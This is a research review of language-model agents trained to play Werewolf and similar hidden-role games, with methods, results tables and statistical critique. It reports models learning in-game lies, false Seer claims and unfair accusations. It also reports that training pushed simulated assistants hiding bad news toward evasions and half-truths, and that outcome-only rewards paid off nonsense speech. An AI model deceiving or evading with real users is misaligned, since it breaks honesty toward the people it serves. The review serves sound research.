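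For larger games, the team trained a policy to pick one of six tactics: offering evidence, accusing someone or defending someone, each done honestly or deceptively. A speech is honest if it is consistent with what the speaker knows or believes. A language model first writes down its beliefs about everyone's role. The program turns the discussion and these beliefs into a vector, the policy uses the vector to pick a tactic, and the language model writes a speech that follows the tactic.

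The policy learned from a fixed record of 120 five-player games because playing live against slow language models would have taken too long. GPT-4 played every seat in these games, which contained 1,800 speaking turns. The training method, conservative Q-learning, estimates how well each tactic works and lowers its estimates for tactics that the record doesn't support. Training took about two and a half hours on one consumer graphics card. GPT-4 chose a deceptive tactic in 75% of its turns when it started as a werewolf but in about 2% when it started as a villager, so the record contained very little evidence about when a villager should lie.

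In one published example, the agent starts as the Robber, takes Player 4's card and becomes a werewolf. Without the policy, it tells everyone about the swap, so the others can work out that it is now a werewolf. With the policy, it chooses the "deceptive evidence" tactic, claims to be the Seer and vouches for Player 2.

In the main test, the agent being evaluated played five-player games with four other agents that formed beliefs but had no tactics.

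| Agent under test | Win rate against Gemini agents | Win rate against GPT-4 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs, no tactic | 40% | 32% |
| Random tactic | 37% | 32% |
| Language model picks the tactic | 62% | 37% |
| Trained policy picks the tactic | 70% | 50% |

Choosing a tactic at random did not help, so the benefit came from choosing well. Each figure comes from only 30 games and has a standard error of about 9 points. The jump from 40% to 70% is probably real, but the trained policy's lead over a language model that chooses its own tactic, 8 points in one column and 13 in the other, could easily be due to chance.

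Jin and colleagues also returned to the three-player case and measured how much the players could gain in total if each switched to the best reply against the others. A lower total means play is closer to equilibrium. Agents with the trained policy scored lower than agents that picked tactics by prompt. But crude play can also score low. Gemini agents scored lower than GPT-4 agents because Gemini's two werewolves tended to vote for the Robber together, which left him with no better reply.

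### Counterfactual regret minimization

Jin's team called its hand-made list of tactics a major limitation because the list depends on the particular game. Latent space policy optimization, which Xu and colleagues released in 2025, instead derives the categories from the agent's own speech and revises them as the agent changes. It uses the seven-player game and Llama-3-8B, a fairly small open model.

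The model first plays 1,000 games against itself. As in the team's earlier method, it writes three different statements whenever a player has to speak, but here the program picks one at random. The program then turns every statement into a vector, and a standard clustering algorithm divides each role's statements into groups with similar meanings. In the first round, the werewolves get three groups and every other role gets two. From then on, "make a statement from group 2" counts as a move, so the game has a short list of moves at every point.

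The team used counterfactual regret minimization, the method behind several strong poker programs, to find a good strategy for this simplified game. The regret for a move is how much better it would have done than the player's current mixture of moves. The algorithm adds up the regrets over many rounds, ignores moves whose total is negative, and plays the others in proportion to their totals.

Suppose a werewolf has three kinds of speech and starts by using each a third of the time. The payoffs below are invented.

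| | Pose as a villager | Claim to be the Seer | Admit to being a werewolf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff in round 1 | 3 | 6 | −9 |
| Regret in round 1 | 3 | 6 | −9 |
| Probability in round 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Payoff in round 2 | 3 | 0 | −9 |
| Regret in round 2 | 2 | −1 | −10 |
| Total regret | 5 | 5 | −19 |
| Probability in round 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

In round 1 the average payoff is (3 + 6 − 9) / 3 = 0, so each regret equals the payoff. Claiming to be the Seer did best and becomes twice as likely as posing as a villager. By round 2 the village side has also adjusted and trusts Seer claims less. The werewolf's mixture now earns 1/3 × 3 + 2/3 × 0 = 1, so the regret is 3 − 1 = 2 for posing as a villager and 0 − 1 = −1 for claiming to be the Seer. Over the two rounds, both regrets total 5, so the werewolf divides its speeches evenly between the two disguises, which is harder for an opponent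 to exploit than a fixed habit.

The algorithm repeats this calculation at every decision in a game. It is called "counterfactual" because it weights each situation by how likely the other players' moves and the deal of the roles were to bring it about, leaving out the player's own probability of heading there. If that probability were included, a werewolf that seldom claimed to be the Seer would learn almost nothing about what to do after making the claim.

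Even with speech reduced to groups, seven-player Werewolf is too large to search completely. The team played out sample games, searched a few moves ahead from points within them, and trained a neural network to estimate the regrets. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average strategy provably approaches an equilibrium. That guarantee doesn't extend to seven players with different information, so the strategy has to be judged by its results.

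### Retraining the model and redrawing the groups

The team then uses the learned strategy to fine-tune the language model. They had stored all three statements for each speaking turn, and each statement belongs to a group with an estimated regret. Training on pairs of statements makes the model more likely to write the one from the better group. The paper says here that lower regret is better, but in its formula a higher total marks the more profitable move, so this is probably a slip or a reversed sign. The retrained model plays another 1,000 games, each role gets one more group, and the cycle repeats.

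In the first round, the werewolves' speeches fell into three groups: hiding among the villagers, claiming to be the Seer or Doctor, and accidentally revealing that they were werewolves. In later rounds the accidental confessions disappeared, and new groups included Seer claims with invented checks and speeches that defended a teammate while steering suspicion elsewhere. The Seer's speeches began in two groups, keeping quiet and revealing everything. By the third round, one group was made up of appeals to all the villagers to vote for the same suspect. The number of groups rises by design, so a higher count alone proves nothing, but the content of the new groups suggests that the model had started to say different things.

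The team tested the agent from each round in 100 games per side against the agent from the third round.

| Round | Win rate as village side | Win rate as werewolves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 54% |
| 2 | 23% | 63% |
| 3 | 27% | 73% |

The werewolves' gain of 19 points is almost three times its standard error. The village side's gain of 9 points is less certain, although its members' accuracy in identifying werewolves also rose from 59% to 72%.

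Against the same opponent, the earlier method of choosing among generated candidates won 25% of games as the village side and 69% as werewolves, only 2 and 4 points below the new method. Each figure comes from 100 games, so gaps this small are no evidence of a difference. Simple prompted agents did clearly worse, winning 16% as the village side and 58% as werewolves.

Xu and colleagues report a single ablation, in which they removed the fine-tuning. The reduced agent still used the learned strategy to choose a group, but it guided an unmodified language model with stored examples from that group. It won 25% of games as the village side and 63% as werewolves, compared with 30% and 70% for an agent with one round of fine-tuning. Both differences could be due to chance. The team did not test fine-tuning without regret minimization, so the experiment can't show whether the game-solving step improved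 play.

An outside team, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), later tested the method on a much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, in *CaM-Wolf*. They played 50 games per side against an untrained, prompted copy of the same model. Averaged over both sides, latent space policy optimization won 58% of games and choosing among candidates won 57%. Against prompted GPT-4o agents, latent space policy optimization raised Qwen's average win rate only from 44% to 48%. Zhang's team was promoting a rival system, but its results, like the original ones, showed the two earlier methods performing about equally well.

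### What the categories leave out

All three systems throw away part of what players say, and they do it at different points.

| System | What the learned strategy receives | What it decides | What it leaves to the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Claims about each player | Its own claims about each player | Reasons and wording |
| Jin and colleagues | The whole discussion, as a vector | One of six tactics | The target, reasons and wording |
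| Xu and colleagues | The groups of earlier statements | One of two to five groups | The target, reasons and wording |

Player 5 could counter-claim by saying only that he checked Player 3 and found a werewolf, or he could add that he chose her because she seemed oddly calm when the moderator announced Player 4's death. The added reason gives the other players something to discuss and may persuade more of them. The Thinker would receive the same entries for both versions, so it could not learn to prefer the one with a reason.

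The groups in latent space policy optimization are coarser still. A werewolf in the seven-player game can accuse any of six people, but has at most five groups to choose from. A false Seer claim against Player 3 and one against Player 6 may well be in the same group. If Player 3 is the real Seer and Player 6 is a villager whom nobody suspects, these are very different moves, but the regret for the group averages over them. This lost distinction matters less in actual play, because the fine-tuned model reads the full discussion and writes its own sentence, but it still affects what the strategy can teach the model.

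Wu's team tested the effect of making the categories too narrow by building a variant modelled on Cicero, Meta's agent for the board game Diplomacy, which bases its messages on planned moves. In this variant, the Thinker received only a prediction of the speaker's next action from each speech and passed only its own next action to the Presenter. The variant won 34% of its games, compared with 54% for the version that used the full table of claims. Early speakers often mention several people they might vote for and decide later, so their next vote is a poor summary of what they said. A third version, in which GPT-4 proposed three tables of claims and a trained network chose one, won 48%. It learned from only 1,000 recorded games and had no self-play, so its lower win rate may be due to its training.

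Wording alone seems to matter much less, at least when the listeners are language models. In *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in a version of Werewolf that stores the content of each statement separately from its wording. They saved 30 seven-player games at the start of each day, rewrote one player's sentences in simpler or richer language or with a different kind of politeness, and replayed the day. The rewrites had to keep the target, the reasons and the degree of certainty. Over 4,335 replays, the other players' trust in the speaker did not change. Simpler or richer language changed about 4 percentage points more of their votes than a neutral paraphrase did, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Replaying a day without any rewriting changed 14% of the votes.

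A single DeepSeek model played every seat in that experiment, so it offers no evidence about human listeners. The politeness test is also less reliable because two reviewers agreed that the meaning had survived in only 1 of 13 sentences that the program had rewritten as hints. Still, the finding suggests that dropping style does little harm among such agents. It doesn't show whether the same is true of dropping reasons or targets, because Li and colleagues deliberately kept those fixed.

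Newer systems have begun to do without categories of speech. Zhang and colleagues trained their own agent to reason about roles. The model must cite the observations behind each guess, and it gains a point if the guess is right and loses one if it is wrong. The program then deletes a cited observation from the game log and has a language model guess again. If the answer stays the same, the observation made no difference, and the agent loses part of a point for citing it. This agent averaged 70% against the prompted Qwen agents, 12 percentage points above latent space policy optimization, but each figure comes from only 100 games, so the gap is only suggestive. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) describes training on One Night Werewolf, classic Werewolf and Avalon, another game of hidden roles. The model answers every prompt in free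 text, which is used directly as its move.

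## Training the language model itself on games

Training improves a model that writes its moves as free text by changing its weights, the numbers that determine what it writes. It is hard to decide which text to reward because a nine-player game contains dozens of speeches, votes and night actions, but the rules determine only which team won. Some researchers have therefore graded each move separately, while others reward only the result and have the model play a very large number of games.

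### Imitating expert players

In *Multi-agent KTO*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) graded the moves in a nine-player game with three werewolves, three ordinary villagers, a Seer, a Witch and a Guard. As in Wu and colleagues' game, the werewolves win by eliminating either all the ordinary villagers or all the special roles.

Wu's team had thousands of recorded human games, but the recordings didn't show why players acted as they did. Ye's team collected 331 games from 17 experienced players, who also wrote down their reasons for each night action, speech and vote. The team fine-tuned the 14- and 72-billion-parameter versions of the open model Qwen2.5 to imitate these players. About half of the 25,000 training examples came from the games, and nearly all the rest were general text. A few hundred explained playing techniques and jargon such as "goldwater", which means a player the Seer has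 checked and cleared.

In the game examples, the reasoning comes before the move. Before a speech, for instance, the model writes down which role it will present as its own, which role it will attribute to each other player, and whom it will ask the others to vote for.

Imitation also teaches the model the experts' mistakes. Keeping only the winners' moves wouldn't solve this, because winners make mistakes too.

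### One label per response

The second stage uses an existing method, Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which needs only a label of acceptable or unacceptable for each response. Latent space policy optimization instead trained its model on pairs of statements written for the same moment. Such pairs are hard to collect in a live game because the model makes only one statement at a time, and the other players react only to that one.

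Let r be the logarithm of how many times likelier a response has become since this stage of training began, and let z measure how far the model as a whole has moved from its starting point. KTO gives each response a value:

- 0.7 × σ(β(r − z)) if the response is acceptable.
- 1.0 × σ(β(z − r)) if it is unacceptable.

Here σ is a function that maps any number to a number between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharply the value changes. Training adjusts the weights to raise the total value, which makes acceptable responses more likely and unacceptable ones less likely.

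If β is 1 and z is 0, σ for an acceptable response starts at 1/2, rises to 2/3 when the response has become twice as likely, and reaches 4/5 when it is four times as likely. Each doubling adds less, so training does little more to raise the probability of a response that has already become much more likely. The weights 0.7 and 1.0 also roughly balance the team's 12,000 acceptable and 8,000 unacceptable responses.

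### Grading moves inside a long game

Most of the labels come from simple rules that use the players' true roles and the day's votes. These are the main ones:

| Move | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Seer's check | Finds a werewolf | No rule |
| Witch's antidote, first night | Saves the victim | Saves nobody |
| Witch's poison, later | Kills a werewolf | Kills a village-side player |
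| Guard's protection | Covers a special role, after the first round | Covers a werewolf |
| Village-side vote | Helps exile a werewolf | Helps exile a village-side player, abstains, or departs from the true Seer's vote |
| Seer's speech | Draws no village-side votes | Draws more than half of them |
| Werewolf's speech | The speaker survives the vote | The village side exiles the speaker |

A strong outside model, such as GPT-4o, also checks speeches against the known facts of the game, and a contradiction makes a speech unacceptable.

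Under these rules, the label for a speech measures how well it worked on a particular audience. In the invented game, Players 3 and 5 both claim to be the Seer, and Player 3 is telling the truth. If the other village-side players exile Player 5, his counter-claim gets a bad label and Player 3's claim gets a good one. If they exile Player 3 instead, the labels swap, even though both speeches are the same.

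The rules also reward luck. A Seer who checks one of the eight other players at random on the first night finds a werewolf three times in eight, and the rule credits the choice whenever that happens. Still, these move-by-move labels are much more informative than the final result. In a test with the smaller model, Ye and colleagues instead labelled every move in a won game acceptable and every move in a lost game unacceptable. The model trained on move-by-move labels won 58% of its games against the model trained on these win-or-loss labels. The win-or-loss model won only 47% against the imitation-trained model, so there is no sign that the extra training helped it.

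### Why the other players should vary

When speeches are graded by their effect on the other players, the choice of those players matters. Ye's team found that training by imitation or self-play alone made the model rigid: it did well when two players claimed to be the Seer but much worse when only one did, or more than three. The team therefore collected its KTO data from games that mixed GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and fine-tuned versions of Qwen and Llama, and assigned the roles at random.

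To test the effect of this variety, the team trained another 14-billion-parameter model on the same amount of data from self-play. Each model won half the games when they played each other. Against GPT-4o, the model trained with varied players won 63% of games and the self-play model won 44%. Against the imitation-trained model, whose games had supplied all the self-play model's data, the self-play model won 62% and the model trained with varied players won 52%. If each figure rests on 100 games, as in the team's main tournament, its standard error is about 5 points. The gap against GPT-4o is then unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap against the imitation-trained model is less certain. The results suggest that self-play teaches a model to beat players like itself.

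### The tournament

In the main tournament, one model played all six village-side seats and the other all three werewolves, with 50 games each way. The KTO-trained 72-billion-parameter model had these win rates:

| Opponent | Win rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 65% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62% |
| Imitation only, 72 billion parameters | 58% |
| An agent modelled on Wu and colleagues' system | 53% |
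| Imitation only, 14 billion parameters | 51% |

The wins over the three commercial models are convincing, though all three models date from 2024 and had not been trained on the game. The last two results can't be distinguished from an even contest. Much of the model's strength therefore came from the expert games, and KTO's extra contribution is smaller and less certain. That contribution does show in 260 further games with mixed teams, where the KTO model had the highest rating.

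The team also replaced the Guard with a Hunter, a role that appeared in the expert data but not in the KTO games. The model still had a higher average win rate than the imitation-trained ones. Its average across all opponents was 56%, the same as GPT-4o's, but it won only 46% of its games against GPT-4o.

### What changed in each role

Ye and colleagues then counted how the 72-billion-parameter model used its powers in 50 games on each side against GPT-4o.

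| Measure | Imitation only | After KTO |
|---|---|---|
| **Model on the village side** | | |
| Votes that name a werewolf | 66% | 73% |
| Seer's second check finds a werewolf | 60% | 76% |
| Witch saves the first night's victim | 58% | 100% |
| Witch poisons a werewolf | 48% | 72% |
| Witch poisons a village-side player | 38% | 26% |
| Guard protects a werewolf | 9.5% | 2.3% |
| **Model as the werewolves** | | |
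| GPT-4o's Seer finds a werewolf | 60% | 57% |
| GPT-4o's Witch poisons her own side | 32% | 48% |
| GPT-4o's Guard protects a werewolf | 34% | 35% |

Most of the village-side measures closely match the training labels. The clearest case is the Witch's rescue, since the KTO training data labelled every first-night rescue acceptable and every refusal unacceptable. The rise to 100% therefore shows that the model learned the rule, but is not evidence of better judgement. Opponents can exploit such a rule. In one of the team's games against people, the human werewolves attacked one of their own, and the Witch saved him. He then claimed to be the Seer and got the real Seer exiled, although the village side recovered and won.

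The Witch's use of poison is better evidence of skill, because the model has to identify the werewolves before it can follow the rule. The rise from 48% to 72% is about two and a half times its standard error.

When the trained model played the werewolves, GPT-4o's use of the Witch's poison changed substantially, while the Seer and Guard measures barely changed. The trained werewolves seem to have led the Witch to suspect her own side more often, but with 50 games, the 16-point rise could be chance.

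### Rewarding only the result

Writing a rule for every kind of move takes expert knowledge, and the rules have to change with the game. Letting the model play and rewarding it when its team wins would be simpler. Several research groups tried this in 2026, with mixed results.

*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* reports that a simple training setup was unstable. In this setup, one trained player took different roles among fixed opponents and received 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Its average reward in Werewolf peaked at about 0.88 during training but ended near 0.38. The paper then describes a setup in which one model played a whole side and was rewarded for two intermediate skills, guessing hidden roles and getting others to vote as intended. In the nine-player game, the village side's win rate rose from about 10% to at least 95% during training.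 The trained village side then won between 72% and 96% of its games against nine other models, each of which played the werewolves in 100 games.

In blind ratings, the players' overall score rose from 1.4 to 2.5 out of 5 after this training. Their score for humanlike play rose only from 1.6 to 2.0, which could be chance, and they still made repetitive accusations. The paper describes the raters as human but also implies that one of the opponent models rated games, so it is unclear whether all the scores came from people.

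Zhang and colleagues also rewarded their agent for an intermediate skill, guessing roles in its reasoning. They trained it on 3,000 speaking turns from 500 recorded games, comparing eight answers to each turn, rather than having it play games to the end.

Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, All Roles*, used one small model, Qwen3-4B, for every player and rewarded whichever side won. Because one side wins every game, some players always earn a reward, even if everyone talks nonsense. Without safeguards, the training collapsed. Small models repeated other players' sentences, recited the game's instructions or mixed languages, and were still rewarded when their side won.

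Jiang and colleagues first had the model imitate expert games from Ye and colleagues' data. During later training, GPT-5 judged each statement for naturalness, reasoning and format, and a statement that failed got no reward of its own. With these safeguards, the werewolves' win rate rose from about 55% to 72%. The team reports no comparable figure for the village side.

### Comparing repeats of the same deal

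Rewarding only the game's result worked better for He, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*. They call this reward verifiable because the game's rules decide who won, without a judge's opinion. Their Werewolf game has six players: two werewolves, a Seer, a Witch and two ordinary villagers. They trained the model on Werewolf and two other hidden-role games, Undercover and Insider, and held back three more (Spyfall, Resistance and Chameleon) to test whether the skills carried over.

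The team first trained Qwen3-4B to imitate the turns of three stronger models in 292 games that those models had won. They then used group relative policy optimization, which compares each playthrough with others that began in the same way. For each update, the program prepared 36 deals, each with fixed seats and roles, and played each one eight times. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and the model wins two of the eight. The average reward is then −0.5. Subtracting this average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each win a score of about 1.7 and each loss about −0.6. Training then makes every response in a winning playthrough more likely and every response in a losing one less likely, in proportion to the score.

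A win from a poor position therefore counts for more than a win from a good one, and if all eight playthroughs end the same way, they all score zero. The method still credits bad moves in a winning game, but these errors can average out over many repeats. The main run used about 52,000 games, with 288 playthroughs for each of its 180 updates.

The trained model held only one seat during these games. Frozen copies of the imitation-trained model played its teammates, and Google's larger Gemma-3-27B played the opposing side. In the head-to-head tests, the trained model filled every seat on its team.

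| Qwen3-4B against Gemma-3-27B | Three training games | Three held-out games |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33% | 39% |
| With a strategy guide written by GPT-5 | 42% | 43% |
| After imitation | 57% | 40% |
| After 180 updates | 81% | 54% |

Each figure comes from 360 games. In Werewolf, the trained village side voted together for a werewolf on the first day in 37 of 60 games and won 36 of those, so it won at least 60% of its games. In a game of this size with no special roles, villagers who guessed together would win about 13% of the time (2/5 × 1/3). After imitation training alone, the village side agreed on a werewolf in 15 games and won nine of them.

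The gain in the training games is well supported, because a second run reached the same level and ten runs on about half as many games averaged 75%. The gain in the held-out games is much less certain. He and colleagues reported the main run at 180 updates because that was when it scored highest on the held-out games. The second run had fallen to 38% by then, slightly below the imitation-trained model, and the ten smaller runs averaged 46%. A gain of about 6 points is therefore a safer estimate than 15.

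Which seats the model played during training also affected how well its skills carried over to held-out games. When it played its whole team, it did as well in the training games but won only about 47% of the held-out ones. When it played both teams, it won 43% of the held-out games after 40 updates, and its output broke down near update 90. Jiang and colleagues also had trouble with one model in every seat.

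### Repeating the Seer

In one Werewolf game after 180 training updates, the trained Seer says she has checked Donald and cleared him. She then says that "Kathleen and Laura are pushing for Shirley to be targeted" and that she is leaning towards voting for those two. The other three village-side players repeat her accusation word for word, including Shirley, who ends up talking about herself in the third person. All four vote for Kathleen, who is a werewolf, and the village side wins.

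Across all six games, 43% of the trained model's speeches nearly copied an earlier one in the same game, up from 19% after imitation training. In Werewolf, the village side voted unanimously in 64% of votes, up from 35%, and Seers announced their checks in 63% of their speeches, also up from 35%.

Repeating the Seer's accusation makes some sense as coordination, because it tells everyone how a player intends to vote. But the three repetitions added no evidence. The Seer's check had cleared Donald and revealed nothing about Kathleen, so four votes depended on one player's reading of the discussion, and nobody offered a second opinion in case she had misread it. The habit would be most dangerous if a werewolf claimed to be the Seer first and the others repeated him.

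The copying habit may also depend on having similar teammates. The model's teammates in training stayed fixed, so it did not learn the habit beside players that were changing in the same way. But those teammates came from the same imitation-trained model, and in the head-to-head tests every village-side player was a copy of the trained one. Testing whether it can coordinate with strangers would require seating one trained villager among people or other models, who might well distrust a player who only repeats others. GPT-6 Luna, which rated how believable the players were, gave lower scores as copying increased, and its explanations often mentioned the copying.

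The model does not seem to need to repeat the exact wording of a speech to keep its votes together. Between updates 180 and 240, near-copies fell from 43% to 24% of speeches, while the share of majority-side votes cast against a hidden player in the training games rose from 82% to 91%. In all ten smaller runs, near-copies still made up between 45% and 59% of speeches at the end.

Copying also cannot prove that a player is on the village side, because the hidden players learned to copy too. At 120 updates, 45% of their speeches nearly copied an opponent's, compared with 2% after imitation training. In Chameleon, for example, four citizens know a secret word and the fifth player, the Chameleon, does not. Each player gives a one-word clue, and then everyone votes on who the Chameleon is. In one game, the trained model plays the Chameleon against Gemma citizens. It repeats one citizen's clue,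 "wool", and then another citizen's accusation against Laura, whose clue was "south". Everyone votes for Laura, who is innocent, and the Chameleon wins.

### Where the learned habits fail

When the trained model played as a citizen in Chameleon, it gave the secret word itself as a clue 20% of the time, up from 5% after imitation training. This is a serious mistake because a Chameleon who is caught can still win by naming the word. Openness helps the village side in Werewolf, and the model may have carried that habit into Chameleon. All ten smaller runs showed the same increase, with rates between 8% and 37%.

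With longer training, the model played the hidden roles worse in the held-out games. Between 180 and 240 updates, the win rate rose from 81% to 86% in the training games but fell from 54% to 45% in the held-out games. In Resistance, two spies win by secretly sabotaging missions. The share of their missions on which the trained spies played the sabotage card fell from 98% to 60% by 240 updates, and their wins fell from 52 to 27 out of 60. In another game, one caught Chameleon talked about needing to eat some cheese and then guessed its own clue, "moo", as the secret word.

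Only the majority side's gains carried over to a new opponent. Against Qwen3.8-27B, which the model had not played against in training, the majority side's win rate over all six games rose from 41% after imitation to 57% after 180 updates. The hidden side's win rate stayed at 37.5%, although it had risen from 52% to 74% against Gemma. The model's deception seems to have been fitted to Gemma's weaknesses. Training against a mix of opponents, as Ye and colleagues did, might have prevented this, but He and colleagues used only one.

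The kind of deception also changed. After 180 updates, hidden players accused someone they knew to be innocent in 34% of their speeches, up from 22% after imitation, while statements they knew to be false fell from 13% to 8%. An unfair accusation is safer than a false claim about the game because other players can check the claim. A similar shift appeared in 290 simulated conversations outside the games, in which an assistant had a reason to hide bad news. Outright falsehoods fell from 47% of conversations after imitation to 31% after 240 updates, but evasions and half-truths rose from 27% to 45%, and the share of truthful conversations hardly changed.

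## Werewolf Arena: models bid to speak and play each other

*Werewolf Arena* (Bailis, Friedhoff and Chen, July 2024), from Google Research, uses the game to compare language models, whereas the systems described above were all built to play it better. It had six unmodified models play one another, all with the same prompts and the same program. The researchers also released their code, which later projects have reused.

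### The set-up

The game uses the common eight-player line-up. Each player gets a name drawn from a pool of 17, and the program shuffles the list of names before every vote and night action to guard against bias toward the first or last name. A vote eliminates a player only if more than half of the voters name that player. Otherwise, the next night begins without an elimination. *Even More Deception* (Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues, 2026), which reuses the code, adds that one werewolf picks the victim alone, because the two cannot confer, and that the game never reveals an eliminated player's role.

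Each player has two kinds of memory. Observational memory records events, such as deaths and exiles, and what the player knows because of its role, such as the results of a Seer's checks. Reflective memory holds a summary of each day's debate, which the model writes when the round ends. Both go into the prompt for every later decision.

A debate lasts eight turns, the same as the number of players at the start of the game. Players compete for the turns, so some may not get one.

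### Bidding for a turn

In the other systems, players speak in an order that the program fixes or draws at random. In Werewolf Arena, every player makes a bid before each turn, choosing one of five levels:

| Bid | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | I would rather listen for now |
| 1 | I have some general thoughts |
| 2 | I have something critical and specific to add |
| 3 | My point is too urgent to wait another turn |
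| 4 | Another player has just spoken to me, so I have to answer |

The highest bidder speaks next. If several players tie, the program picks one at random, with better odds for anyone mentioned in the previous turn, so an accused player usually gets a chance to answer.

In one game, the Seer exposes a werewolf named Ginger. Ginger bids 4 to speak, and so does her fellow werewolf Jackson, who wants to defend her, according to his private reasoning. The other players bid 0 or 2. Keeping the bids secret helps Jackson, because a player who is desperate to speak when somebody else has been accused would look suspicious.

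Most players bid 0 at the start of a debate, when there is little to discuss, and more of them want to speak as it goes on. Players who have just been mentioned bid 4, the level written for that situation, about 40% of the time.

Bidding carries no penalty, so a player could bid 4 every time. *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) widened the scale to 0 to 10 and reduced the later influence of players who often bid too high.

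### Votes between sentences

Bailis and colleagues asked all the players after every turn how they would vote if the debate ended there, to see how each statement changed opinion. These synthetic votes do not affect the game and are not kept in the players' memory.

In one debate, the Seer says that a player named Derek is a werewolf. Some players immediately vote for Derek and others for the Seer. Derek invents a role for himself and accuses someone else, which turns an undecided villager against him. The Doctor still suspects the Seer, and changes his vote only after a third player, Tyler, backs her and points out Derek's suspicious behavior.

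The team measures disagreement with voting entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the votes cast for player i, and the sum covers everyone who gets a vote. If all votes go to one player, H is 0. It rises as the votes spread out. The six survivors in the invented game, where Players 3 and 5 both claim to be the Seer, could divide in these ways:

| Votes | Entropy | More than half for one player? |
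|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.58 | No |
| 4, 1, 1 | 1.25 | Yes |
| 3, 3 | 1.00 | No |
| 4, 2 | 0.92 | Yes |
| 5, 1 | 0.65 | Yes |

A 3–3 split has lower entropy than a 4–1–1 split, but only the 4–1–1 split removes a player. Entropy also doesn't depend on who the votes target. A 4–2 split between the werewolf and the true Seer has an entropy of 0.92 whichever of them gets the four votes.

Across the tournament, entropy fell during each debate, most steeply in the early rounds. On average, a majority for one player formed between the second and fifth utterance, depending on the round. Bailis and colleagues take this as a sign that bidding brings out decisive information early. But they did not run the same games with a fixed speaking order, so the models may agree quickly whoever speaks first. They also noticed that players repeated themselves in later rounds, when few were left to fill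 eight turns, and suggested ending a debate once a majority forms. That would save time, but players who had settled on the wrong person would lose their remaining chances to reconsider.

### Why the simulated village almost never wins

Bailis and colleagues support their emphasis on communication with a simulation of 100,000 games in which nobody speaks. The village wins 1.2% of them. The earlier calculation gave 22.9% for eight players who guess, so something other than lack of information must be lowering the simulated village's win rate.

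The difference is in how the simulation counts votes. In the 22.9% calculation, the village exiles one randomly chosen player every day. In the simulation, each player votes separately and at random, except that the werewolves never vote for each other. An exile needs more than half of the votes, and separate random votes seldom produce that majority.

On the first day, if the night's kill succeeded, two werewolves face five village-side players. Exile takes four votes out of seven. Only the five village-side players ever vote for a werewolf, and each picks a given werewolf with probability 1/6. The chance that at least four of them pick the same one is

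5 × (1/6)⁴ × (5/6) + (1/6)⁵ = 26/7,776, or 0.33%

With two werewolves, that comes to 0.67%. The same method gives the other figures below, for a game in which every kill succeeds and no vote does.

| | Day 1: 7 players | Day 2: 6 players | Day 3: 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| A werewolf leaves | 0.7% | 0.3% | 3.1% |
| A village-side player leaves | 5.5% | 3.8% | 22.9% |
| Nobody leaves | 93.9% | 95.9% | 74.0% |

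The first kill after the third day leaves as many werewolves as villagers, and the village usually loses without having exiled anybody. Calculating every possible outcome under the printed rules gives the village a win rate of 1.0% without the Doctor. The Doctor's random saves raise it to about 1.2%, the figure the team reports.

So the drop from 22.9% to about 1% comes from the voting rule combined with the lack of agreement. Players who knew nothing but could agree on a random target would recover nearly all of the loss. The simulation shows that a village needs to talk under this majority rule, but it mostly measures the value of choosing a common target rather than the value of reasoning or persuasion.

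A second version of the simulation adds a Seer who announces every werewolf she finds, and everyone believes her. The accused player leaves the game at once, without a vote. Bailis and colleagues report that the village side then wins 100% of games, but their printed rules cannot produce that result. The werewolves kill before the Seer makes her first check. They choose her with probability 1/6, and the Doctor, who picks a player to protect at random, fails to save her with probability 7/8, so she dies before checking anyone in 7/48 of games, or about 15%. The village then returns to silent random voting. Even a Seer who survives the first night checks players at random and may die before she finds both werewolves. Without the Doctor, the printed rules give the village side a win rate of roughly 40%, close to the 47% that Wang's simulation gives for an honest Seer in a game of this size.

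### One hundred games among six models

The tournament consisted of 100 games. It began with two round-robins, one among three Gemini models from Google and the other among three GPT models from OpenAI. Each pair of models played 10 games, with each model playing the village side in five, and each model also played five games against itself. The two best models then met in a 10-game final.

Gemini 1.5 Pro beat Gemini Pro and Gemini Flash both as the villagers and as the werewolves. GPT-4 was slightly ahead of GPT-4o, and GPT-3.5 was the only model whose games against itself were clearly lopsided. In the final, Gemini 1.5 Pro did better than GPT-4, especially as the villagers. No other Gemini model played a GPT model, so the tournament does not rank all six.

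A win rate from 10 games has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, or a 95% margin of about 31 points either way. Two equally good models would split 10 games 7–3 or more unevenly about a third of the time. For one side of a pairing, with five games, the margin is about 44 points. Bailis and colleagues acknowledge that they played too few games for robust results. Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* later extended their design to seven models and also used 10 matches per pair. *Game Arena* reports 31,472 games of Werewolf.

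The team also compared the models' speaking styles. GPT-4 wrote long, formal statements and showed little emotion, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's statements were shorter and more sarcastic. One Gemini werewolf, tired of being questioned, asked whether his accuser had found a "Werewolf Detector" on Amazon. GPT-4's werewolves tended to hint at suspicions in the language of teamwork, asking, for instance, whether anyone else had noticed how keen another player was to prove himself. The Gemini villagers often found GPT-4's wordiness suspicious, and the team suggests that it contributed to GPT-4's defeat.

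GPT-4 also talked more often than Gemini. Its werewolves spoke 3.13 times per round, compared with 1.75 for Gemini's, and its village side spoke 6.25 times, compared with 4.86. Both differences reflect the same finding, because the two sides share eight turns per round and each model's village side gets the turns that the other model's werewolves don't take. An equal share for two werewolves among seven players would be about 2.3 turns, so GPT-4's werewolves spoke more than their share and Gemini's spoke less.

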